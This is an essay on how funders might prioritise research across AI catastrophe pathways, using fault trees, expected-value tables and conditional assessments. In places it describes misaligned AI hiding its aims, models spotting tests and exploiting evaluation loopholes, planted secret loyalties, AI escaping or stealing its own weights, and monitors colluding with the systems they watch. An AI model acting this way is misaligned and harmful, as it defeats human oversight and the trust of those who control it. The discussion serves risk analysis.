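# Prioritising separate research agendas for distinct AI risk pathways under uncertainty

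## AI risk pathways, research programmes and the allocation question

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe in several ways, but the people and money available to prevent one are limited. An advanced AI system might take control from its makers, a terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen, or a head of state might use it to end a democracy. A foundation with a fixed budget must choose which danger its next grant will address. A laboratory makes the same choice when it assigns staff, and a researcher's choice of speciality commits them for years. Work on one danger may do nothing to reduce another, so resources spent on the first are unavailable for the second.

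Writers disagree about how large a harm must be to count as a catastrophe. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, confine themselves to human extinction, because it is concrete and almost everyone agrees that it matters. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, uses a far lower threshold, such as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in damage. The choice of threshold affects where effort goes, because an epidemic that kills two million people would count only under the lower one.

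### Five pathways to catastrophe

A *pathway* is a causal route from initial conditions to a catastrophe caused by AI. Five pathways matter most here.

Most people associate AI risk with takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the usual version of this scenario, in which such systems act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after a period of deception.

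*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, and its most serious forms are biological and cyber attacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Companies' own security analyses also indicate that malicious actors, including state-linked groups, already use AI tools in cyber operations.

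A small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power over a country. Rulers today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies three developments that would weaken this check: an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people's exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy or hacking.

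*Gradual disempowerment* is the step-by-step loss of people's influence over society as AI replaces them, without any single seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve human interests largely because they need human labour. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say, and companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to push politics and culture in the same direction.

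The last pathway is conflict among AI systems or their owners. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict as a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Two sides that would both prefer a settlement may still fight because neither can trust the other to keep its word. This can happen even when every system does exactly what its owner wants, so aligning systems with their owners does not prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge.

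According to Kulveit and colleagues, takeover and misuse have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI. They have an interest in making this claim because they are arguing for a third pathway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanism behind gradual scenarios such as theirs and points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

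### What a research programme consists of

A *research agenda* is a set of questions whose answers should make one or more pathways less likely or less harmful. A *research programme* is an agenda together with the people, money and methods that serve it. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, published an agenda on conflict involving powerful AI. The agenda's questions include how AI systems could make credible commitments and how they could bargain without destructive fights. The Center's full-time researchers and a fund for outside projects turn this agenda into a programme. Someone could think the questions are excellent but doubt that these researchers, with this money, will answer them.

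A research agenda can also exist without a programme to carry it out. Critch and Krueger set out 29 directions for technical research, each with a motivating scenario and a note on possible side effects, but expressly decline to argue for any order of priority among them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is similarly broad, and its chapter on risk assessment alone covers topics from the evaluation of single systems to their effects on society and the risk of losing control of them. Documents like these help readers see what there is to work on, but a funder who can afford only four of the 29 directions still has to choose which four.

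*Cross-cutting research* reduces risk on several pathways at once. Forethought recommends that developers audit their models for secret loyalties. An audit method that can find a loyalty planted by a chief executive might also find a hostile aim that nobody planted, so the same research could help against both a human coup and an AI takeover. It would help much less against gradual disempowerment, because that can happen without AI systems hiding anything.

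The *expected value* of an action is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its value. If an event has a 2% chance of killing 100 million people, the expected loss is two million lives. *Timelines* are a probability distribution over when AI able to transform the world will arrive. One forecaster might put 30% on arrival before 2030, 40% on the 2030s and 30% on some later date or never. Planning depends on this spread of probabilities, which a single-year forecast leaves out.

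### Three questions that come apart

People often confuse three questions about an AI risk pathway: how bad it is, how good the research on it is, and what one more unit of effort would achieve. Usually they assume that the next researcher should work on whichever pathway is the most dangerous.

The severity of a pathway depends on its probability and the harm it would do. The quality of the research depends on whether its methods are sound and whether its results would change what happens. The *marginal value* of the work is the expected benefit of one more unit of effort, given the effort that others have already made or will probably make. A field can have little use for another person precisely because the danger it addresses is terrible and excellent people are already working on it.

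An example with invented figures shows how far apart the answers can be.

| | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 2% |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 million | 100 million |
| Expected deaths | 10 million | 2 million |
| Researchers at work now | 1,000 | 20 |
| Fall in the chance from ten more researchers | 0.01 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved by the ten | 10,000 | 100,000 |

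Pathway A is five times as bad as pathway B. Suppose that the research on A is also better, and that the thousand people working on it have already reduced its probability from 20% to 10%. They have done the easier work, so ten newcomers would add little. The twenty researchers on pathway B have barely started, so ten newcomers could take up basic problems that nobody has touched. The newcomers would save ten times as many lives in expectation by working on B as by working on A.

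The whole result depends on the last two rows, which in practice are the hardest to fill in. If the catastrophe on pathway A would kill more than a billion people, with everything else the same, the ten should go to A instead. A small field may be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, and if pathway B's problems only look easy to people who have not tried them, the ten should also go to A.

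The Center on Long-Term Risk called the risk of astronomical suffering from conflict among the most "important, tractable, and neglected" of its kind. Multiplying those three factors is a common way to estimate marginal value. A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a research digest, agreed that the problems were neglected and thought the center's research agenda a sensible choice for anyone whose ethics puts preventing extreme suffering far above preventing extinction. The reviewer recommended other safety research for everyone else, because an AI system indifferent to people was both a likelier failure and one more open to technical work. Another commenter replied that suffering might be unusually tractable, since a small group that cared strongly about it would meet little opposition. The two differed on ethics, probability and tractability. Neither criticised the quality of the agenda,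 and a judgement on its quality would not have resolved their disagreement.

Official reports tend only to rank dangers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, sustained monitoring for those that build up slowly, and tests before deployment where the damage might be irreversible. This is a reasonable scheme for a regulator, who has to respond to every danger. A research funder also needs to know who is already working on each danger and what they lack.

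### Why past data settle so little

An insurer can price fire cover because thousands of houses burn every year. None of the five catastrophes has happened. Critch and Krueger show what a base rate can do in a friendlier case, that of human extinction from natural causes. They use Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a run of similar trials. If the event has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it occurs in the next trial at

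(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

No natural catastrophe has wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so *s* is 0, *n* is 100, and the chance for the next century is 1/102, a little under 1%. The calculation is crude, but it rests on relevant evidence, because centuries are much alike for this purpose. If the trials are instead years in which AI systems have been capable of overpowering humanity, and there have been none, *n* is 0 and the formula gives one half. That figure is only the rule's starting assumption and contains no information about AI.

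Analysts therefore use substitutes. The World Internet Conference draws on incident records, model tests and expert judgement, each of which favours some pathways over others. Incident records, for example, favour misuse, which leaves victims and police files. The Conference finds that misuse, false information and failures of critical systems already do real harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Even for misuse, Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-assisted crime are limited. According to Computer Weekly's report of their findings, the evidence in February 2026 was insufficient to determine when or how loss of control might occur. A funder who followed the incident counts would put nearly all funding into misuse, which might be right, but the counts can't establish that.

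Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability before release. This most affects estimates of takeover risk, where a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety because the pathway involves a system that conceals its aims.

The pathways also overlap, which makes their probabilities hard to add or even compare. Forethought describes a scenario in which a coup leader relies on secretly misaligned AI systems, holds power for a while, and then loses it to them. One analyst might record this as a coup and another as a takeover. If someone gives takeover a 10% chance and a coup 5%, the chance of at least one happening is between 10% and 15%, depending on the chance that both happen.

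There is also no standard list of pathways. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with no separate chapter on coups or on conflict among AI systems. Google DeepMind uses four risk areas. The World Internet Conference uses five and leaves out military uses of AI, which account for a good part of the danger of a coup. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published risks, has a single entry for conflict, collusion and failures of coordination among AI systems. These choices can change how pathways rank even when the underlying risks stay the same. For example, someone who splits misuse into biological and cyber attacks may rank each below takeover, even if they would rank misuse as a whole above it.

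Nobody knows how much time research programmes have to produce results before the dangers arrive. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey that asked machine-learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average forecast gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Respondents from Asia expected it in 30 years and North Americans in 74. Ten years after the survey, Bengio and colleagues still consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. This uncertainty affects which programmes to fund, because one that needs ten years to produce results is worth almost nothing if the danger arrives in five.

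Waiting for better data also has risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who can entrench measures that do not work if they act early and leave society exposed if they delay. Research funders face much the same choice, and training people in a new field takes years. If funders wait for clear evidence that a pathway is dangerous, they may then find no trained researchers to hire.

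## When separate pathways need separate research programmes

A funder who decides to act early must still decide how many research fields to build. One programme might reduce the risk on several pathways, or each pathway might need its own. The answer depends largely on how the events that lead to a catastrophe combine.

### Chains and alternatives

A model of a disaster is *conjunctive* if several conditions must all hold before the disaster can happen. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built such a model of takeover by misaligned AI. It has six premises about the period up to 2070:

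1. People become able to build, at an acceptable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it.
2. Strong incentives exist to build and deploy such systems.
3. Safe systems are much harder to build than systems that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power and cause enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
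5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The chance of catastrophe is then the product

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × … × P(6 | 1–5),

where the bar means "given". His estimate came to about 5% in 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. In a chain this long, slightly more pessimism about every step is enough to double the total. Six premises at 61% each multiply to about 5%, and six at 68% each to about 10%.

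If any one premise is false, the catastrophe can't happen by this route. One research programme could target the third premise by making safe systems as easy to build as dangerous ones. Another could target the fifth by finding ways to detect and shut down a power-seeking system before it spreads. Only one has to succeed. A funder might pay for both in case one fails, but both would address the same pathway. Carlsmith notes that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways and leaves those aside.

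In a *disjunctive* model, any one of several conditions is enough to cause disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the views of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an example. The chance of disaster is at most that of the least likely condition in a conjunctive model, and at least that of the most likely condition in a disjunctive one. Suppose five independent routes to catastrophe each have a 5% chance of occurring. The chance that at least one occurs is 23%, and a research programme that closes one route completely lowers it only to 19%.

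*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) applies this logic to the ways an AI system could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Most discussion had assumed a single scenario, in which a superintelligent system escapes from its makers and takes over the world. In a summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala agrees with critics that this scenario is overloaded with specific details, but argues that many others end just as badly.

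An AI system might become free to act by escaping, or its owners might release it for profit, because they are confident it is safe, or out of desperation. It might also run a company while still confined, because its advice has always been right and no manager dares to ignore it. Research on better confinement would help prevent escape, but it would do little to stop owners from releasing a system or managers from obeying a confined one.

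### A fault tree with a shared cause

Real disasters usually mix the two patterns. A catastrophe might happen if conditions A and B both hold, or if condition C holds alone. Engineers draw such mixtures as a *fault tree*, which starts with the disaster and works down through the combinations of events that could produce it. An AND gate means all the events below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the nuclear industry, where a 1975 reactor safety study first used it on a large scale.

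Consider a small tree for two pathways:

- A catastrophe happens if there is a takeover OR a biological attack.
- A takeover happens if competition pushes a developer to release a powerful system without adequate safeguards AND that system has hostile aims.
- A biological attack happens if competition pushes a developer into the same careless release AND a terrorist group uses the system to make a pathogen.

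A *minimal cut set* is a set of events that together produce the catastrophe, but would not if any one of them were missing. This tree has two, {careless release, hostile aims} and {careless release, terrorist use}. Preventing the catastrophe means removing at least one event from each. Alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, can remove only the hostile aims, and defences against pathogens can remove only the terrorist use. Preventing careless releases removes an event from both sets.

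Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a careless release is 50%, of hostile aims 20% and of terrorist use 10%, and that all three are independent.

| Research that succeeds | What it changes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 14% |
| Pathogen defence | Terrorist use falls from 10% to 5% | 12% |
| Alignment | Hostile aims fall from 20% to 10% | 9.5% |
| Reducing competition | Careless release falls from 50% to 25% | 7% |

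Each programme halves one probability, and work on the shared cause reduces the chance of catastrophe the most. But competition among rich companies and governments may be much harder to change than a training method. If the same money reduced the chance of a careless release only to 45%, the chance of catastrophe would still be 12.6%, and the money would be better spent on alignment research.

The tree also omits the possibility that terrorists steal a dangerous system rather than get one through a careless release. Theft adds a third minimal cut set, {theft, terrorist use}. If the chance of theft is 20%, the chance of a biological attack would be 2% even without careless releases. Work on a single event can prevent the disaster only if that event appears in every minimal cut set.

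Independence is a doubtful assumption outside an invented example. Jackson and colleagues find that most current models of AI risk rely on this assumption, and that it is rarely justified because AI capabilities tend to improve together. A system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the connections is laborious because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten.

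Those connections partly determine how many research programmes the world needs. If the five routes, each with a 5% chance, are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 23%, and closing one leaves four open. If all five share one cause and always occur together, that chance is only 5%, and one programme aimed at the cause could close them all.

### An early model of superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew an early fault tree of this kind for AI. Theirs covers one type of scenario, in which a "seed" AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans and gains the power to dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold:

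- such self-improvement is possible;
- someone builds the seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make its goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from doing harm.

Three of these conditions have further branches: that a seed AI is created, that containment fails, and that human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail. Developers might build a seed AI from a novel design, for example, or by emulating a human brain. Barrett and Baum also add measures that could reduce the risk, such as boards that review dangerous research projects. In their diagram, a review board acts separately on each way of building a seed AI, because a measure that spans several branches may affect some more than others. A board might easily stop a large dedicated project but have little influence over an AI that emerges from the internet.

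Barrett and Baum did not know whether some parts of the tree needed an AND gate or an OR gate, so they marked those gates "AND/OR?". One of them sits above four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction while it improves itself, and anything else that might help. Any one of the four might suffice, or all might be necessary, since safe goals are useless if they change later.

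How much a research funder loses by dropping a programme depends on whether safety requires only one measure to succeed or all of them. Suppose that four programmes, one for each measure, have independent 50% chances of success. If one success is enough, the chance of safety is 94%, and dropping a programme does little harm because the others can substitute for it. The chance falls to 6% if all four must succeed, and dropping one then wastes the money spent on the other three. Barrett and Baum name the right combination of measures as a key uncertainty. If research settled it, funders would know how many of the four programmes are necessary.

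The model does not assign probabilities, and its account of a self-improving seed AI leaves out misuse, coups and gradual disempowerment. It is more useful for its structure than as a guide to the whole of AI risk.

### Tests for separation

A fault tree shows which events research has to prevent, but not whether the same people could work on preventing two of them. Five tests help answer that question.

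The *source of harm* is the person, system or process that causes it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether one agent or many produce it. For intentional harm, the paper lists measures such as checking customers' identities, which does not prevent an accident by an honest customer. Its measures for accidents include clearer accountability and analysis of past failures.

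The *point of intervention* is the step at which research could break the chain. This is the most important test, because pathways with very different sources can still pass through the same step. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on ways the arrival of advanced AI could go wrong, recounts a fictional takeover from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which an AI system creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power. Early detection of new viruses and rapid development of vaccines would hinder both that system and a human terrorist, so a single programme on pandemic defence can serve both pathways.

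Expertise limits which problems people can move between. Jackson and colleagues report that experts in a given risk domain are scarce, and that those who also understand AI development are even scarcer. A virologist who can judge whether an AI system's advice would help someone make a pathogen may have nothing to contribute to research on bargaining between AI systems.

Pathways may also need different evidence of progress. If a programme's managers judge it by how often filters stop dangerous biology questions, its staff have little reason to study a slow loss of political influence.

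The last test is whether the pathways have different *deadlines*. A team that expects an attack next year will look for defences it can install quickly, while a team working on a danger 15 years away has time to train students and rebuild its theories. If one manager runs both teams, everyone may end up working on the urgent problem.

Two pathways can warrant separate programmes without differing on all five tests. One programme is usually enough if they share a point of intervention and require the same expertise. If they differ on both, the work will remain largely separate even under a shared programme name.

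### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as skilled people across a wide range of tasks. It groups pathways that call for similar countermeasures, which is close to applying the test of intervention. The sources of harm and points of intervention in the table follow the paper's descriptions, and the other rows extend the tests to each area.

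| | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistakes | Structural risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | A user with bad intent | An AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent | An AI system that does not realise it will cause harm | Interactions in which no single agent is at fault |
| Point of intervention | Access to dangerous capabilities | Training, oversight and limits on what the system can do | Testing and gradual deployment | Norms and institutions |
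| Expertise | Security, biology and other threat domains | Machine learning and security | Safety engineering | Economics, politics and law |
| Evidence of progress | Skilled testers can't obtain dangerous help | Safeguards hold even if the system tries to defeat them | Fewer failures in realistic tests | Institutions keep working as AI spreads |
| Deadline | Before attackers can use a capable model | Before a system can evade control | Before use where errors could be disastrous | Before dependence on AI becomes hard to reverse |

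Misuse and misalignment should have separate research programmes that share some tools. A developer can stop a malicious user by refusing requests or closing an account. Neither measure does much when the AI system itself is the adversary. Shah and colleagues propose treating such a system like an untrusted employee.

AI mistakes have a distinct source, but they don't clearly need a new field. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and they judge severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. This judgement would be weaker if thousands of copies of one system ran critical services, because they might all make the same mistake at once. Even then, engineers could start from existing methods for preventing common-cause failures.

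Structural risks don't fit well into a single research programme. Shah and colleagues leave them out of their plan because each often requires its own approach, and because they are hard for developers to address when the remedies may involve new institutions. That is sensible for a company, but a foundation might reasonably fund the work precisely because developers are badly placed to do it. It would need several programmes, since a treaty on military AI and a plan to preserve citizens' influence in an automated economy require different people.

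The scheme also has a gap that matters for one of the five main pathways. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent. If a company's chief executive used its AI to seize a country, the developer would have intended the harm, so it would be neither. It would also not be a mistake, and it would hardly count as structural, because stopping one person could prevent it. Shah and colleagues say their areas are not exhaustive, so this does not refute the scheme. But a funder who opened one programme for each area might leave nobody working on coups.

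### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, classifies these risks by how they unfold. A *decisive* risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An *accumulative* risk grows through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

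Her example is an imagined 2040 in which five problems make one another harder to handle: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance that erodes trust, economic upheaval and violations of rights. People can no longer tell real documents from forgeries, criminals attack power grids through household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

Suppose society can survive any two of the five troubles but not three. Engineers represent this pattern with a *voting gate*, because neither a simple AND nor a simple OR captures it. The gate has ten minimal cut sets, one for each possible group of three troubles. If each trouble has an independent 30% chance, the chance of collapse is 16%. Eliminating one trouble lowers it to 8%. Making society strong enough to survive any three troubles instead lowers it to 3%.

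With these figures, resilience helps more than completely solving any one problem. The example understates the danger to society, because in Kasirzadeh's account one disruption makes the next more likely. An ordinary fault tree can't represent this feedback, so she uses systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance spreads and grows through economic, political and military institutions.

Her distinction does well on the tests. Research on decisive risks concentrates on very powerful systems and on the period before they can escape control, while research on accumulative risks has to cover many weaker systems, the links between institutions and a deadline nobody can predict. But the five troubles include cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, which programmes on misuse already address. A programme on accumulative risk would duplicate their work if it studied each trouble from scratch. It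 could contribute something new by studying how troubles combine and how much strain institutions can bear.

### The case for fewer programmes

One argument for merging programmes is that the pathways have common causes, above all competition among developers. Sotala lists competition among the reasons an owner might release a dangerous system, and Shah and colleagues fear that it could start a race to the bottom on safety. It also drives the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which firms and states replace people with AI to keep up with their rivals. A company rushing to compete might also neglect security and have a model stolen. On this argument, it would be better to fund one programme that addresses the cause than four that address the symptoms.

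The small fault tree gives part of the case for separate programmes. A shared cause deserves work in proportion to how far research can reduce it, and some pathways bypass it. For example, a terrorist who steals a model can cause harm without any developer releasing one carelessly. The programmes also need different skills, since people who can design a treaty to slow a race between countries are unlikely to be able to inspect a neural network for hidden aims. A common cause is therefore a good reason to create a programme on competition, but a weak reason to close the others.

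Supporters of merging can also point to tools that work on several pathways. Monitoring and access restrictions appear in Google DeepMind's plans for both misuse and misalignment. Good security makes it harder for spies to steal a model and for a misaligned system to copy itself elsewhere. If one team can build these tools for all the pathways, separate teams would duplicate work.

The argument for sharing is stronger here, but a tool built for one adversary may fail against another. A developer can use one AI system to watch for users who ask for help with weapons. The same setup can catch a misbehaving AI if the monitor does not share that AI's aims. The essay on 2030 argues that present models have only "bounded" misalignment, meaning they may misread or overdo an instruction but do not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. On that view, AI monitors should remain useful. But if future models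 begin to conspire, a monitor might join them, even if it has a good record against human terrorists.

Similarly, strict control over who can use a model protects it from theft but does not stop a coup by the people who control it, and can even help them. One group could still build both the monitors and the access controls. Separate specialists should then test these against each pathway, because success against one pathway is too little evidence of success against the others.

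Dividing a small field can waste researchers' time. If every programme needs four people for management, fundraising and computing, a field of 20 researchers has 16 left for research with one programme, but only four with four programmes. This worry is realistic in the field Jackson and colleagues describe, where participants in their workshop of 22 experts feared that risk modelling and AI evaluation were both too short of resources to keep up with new dangers. Jackson and colleagues suggest that groups avoid repeating work by sharing parts of their models, such as common descriptions of how attackers proceed. Cybersecurity has a standard catalogue of this kind, but biological weapons and loss of control have no equivalent.

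Yet some duplication is useful. Jackson and colleagues favour several risk models over one because it is a reason for confidence when models built on different assumptions agree, and researchers can learn which assumptions matter when they disagree. Shah and colleagues want the people who attack a safeguard to be independent of those who designed it, so that they don't share blind spots. Both arguments support independent teams, but those teams could work on the same pathway. A small field could therefore keep independent critics without creating a full programme for every pathway, and the programmes it does create could share computing and administration.

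The last objection is that the pathways overlap too much to divide cleanly. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the files that contain a trained model. The 2030 essay's guess is that if advanced AI turns out badly, the result will be a "hot mess" with many contributing factors and no single cause. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* identifies several dozen scenarios, too many to staff a programme for each.

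Overlap between pathways weakens the case for separate research programmes less than it seems to. The plot in the first example requires both an AI with hostile aims and a willing criminal, so a programme on either misalignment or misuse could stop it. Shah and colleagues therefore expect that applying the measures from each area will usually work on mixed cases, though they allow that some combinations may need their own measures.

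A hot mess, in which many small failures add up to a disaster, is a harder problem because every specialised programme can meet its own goals while the total damage keeps growing. The remedy is to make someone responsible for studying how the failures interact. This could be a small programme, because it can draw on what the specialists already know about each part.

### When one programme is enough

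One programme is better than several if the most promising intervention addresses every important pathway and the same people can carry it out. In pandemic defence, for example, a funder has no reason to pay for one vaccine programme for pandemics caused by terrorists and another for those caused by misaligned AI.

A single programme also makes sense when scenarios differ only in their details. Most of the several dozen scenarios in the classification can share one, because a new scenario for how a takeover might begin requires new staff only if it requires a new defence. If a field has only a handful of competent people, splitting it may leave every part too small to function. They can start together and separate once there are enough of them and they know which problems need different methods.

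A separate research programme is justified when the leading programme could succeed completely and still leave a serious risk pathway open. If every AI system became perfectly obedient to its owner, the danger of takeover by misaligned AI would largely disappear, but a ruler could still use obedient systems to stage a coup, rival owners could still fight, and companies could still replace the workers on whom democratic governments depend. Adding alignment researchers would not address these remaining risks, so the risks need their own programmes, even if those programmes start with a few people and borrow some of their tools.

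## Judging a programme by the pathway it addresses

In a *conditional assessment*, the assessor assumes that a pathway is real and estimates how much of its risk a research programme would remove. This helps assessors judge the research separately from the danger. Otherwise, people who think gradual disempowerment is unlikely may dismiss research on it without reading it, and people who dread engineered pandemics may approve of any project that mentions pathogens. *Why do we need social singularity?* disputes the mechanism behind gradual disempowerment. That criticism may justify a lower estimate of the pathway's probability, but a funder still needs to know whether the research would help if the mechanism did operate.

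### From a research question to a safer world

A *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which a research result is expected to reduce harm in the world. An assessor can divide it into four stages:

- **Relevance:** do the programme's questions bear on a step that the pathway needs?
- **Timing:** will researchers find answers before the danger arrives?
- **Use:** will the people who could act on the answers do so?
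- **Effect:** how much of the risk would then disappear, compared with a world without the programme?

The first three are probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stages succeed. The effect is a fraction of the pathway's risk, and whatever it leaves is the risk that remains even if everything goes well. The share of risk that the programme removes is

P(relevant) × P(in time | relevant) × P(used | relevant and in time) × effect.

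Suppose that a programme develops audits that detect secret loyalties in AI systems, and that plotters will attempt an AI-enabled coup. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the plotters need a system with a hidden loyalty | 80% | 80% |
| Timing: the audits work before the plotters act | 50% | 40% |
| Use: developers let outsiders audit their most powerful systems | 10% | 4% |
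| Effect: audits remove this share of the risk | 60% | 2.4% |

The programme removes 2.4% of the risk, and the main limit is the chance that developers will use its results. If the researchers were certain to finish in time, the programme would still remove only 4.8%. If a new law raised the chance of use to 50%, it would remove 12%. Hiring a lawyer may therefore help more than hiring another engineer. But if no law or argument could move the developers, the money would be better spent on helping the researchers finish in time, even though timing is not the weakest stage.

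The result also depends on how finely the assessor divides the chain. Someone might put the chance of use at 50%, then split it into approval by the engineers, the lawyers, the chief executive and the board. Four approvals at 70% each multiply to 24%, about half the original estimate. Multiplying them this way ignores the fact that the board will probably agree once the other three have.

The research may even increase the risk it was meant to reduce, if plotters read the published audit method and learn to hide loyalties better.

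### Biological misuse and the laboratory trial

A terrorist group that wants to make a virus needs someone who can do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do such work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

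Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, but even that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

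Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 means no effect, so the data are compatible with AI being a slight hindrance, no help or a great help. For the core sequence the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. At that rate, if 66 of every 1,000 novices would succeed unaided, about 87 would succeed with AI, with a plausible range of 46 to 155.

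The trial provides good evidence on a narrow question. It is highly relevant to attacks by beginners but has little relevance to attacks by trained scientists, who already have the skills. It also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which real attackers would have to do.

The programme is strongest at the use stage, because companies already consult tests of dangerous capabilities when they decide on safeguards. The trial also gives them evidence of how helpful novices find AI models, which written tests can't provide. Leading models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, yet both groups of novices in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

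Timing is the weakest stage. Nearly eight months passed between the first session and publication, and the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced systems. Researchers could run a smaller trial with each new generation of models, but it would be even less likely to detect a real effect.

A trial can prevent attacks only if people act on its result. If a company would keep the same safeguards whatever the trial found, the trial would not make that company's models any safer.

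### Gradual disempowerment and the missing measure

Researchers cannot run a comparable trial on gradual disempowerment, because they cannot assign some societies to a future without AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the research priorities that Kulveit and colleagues proposed: distinguishing AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened, and measuring which interventions work. All three require some way to measure influence. The 2026 paper adds that, even for military AI alone, the concept still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly.

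The simplest approach is to measure how much people use AI. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects such indicators for the economy, culture and society. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that many proposed measures don't distinguish empowering uses from disempowering ones. For example, programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost control of their work or gained an excellent tool. Interviewing them could help to tell which.

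In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied effects on individual users by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as the assistant had written them and later regretted it. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

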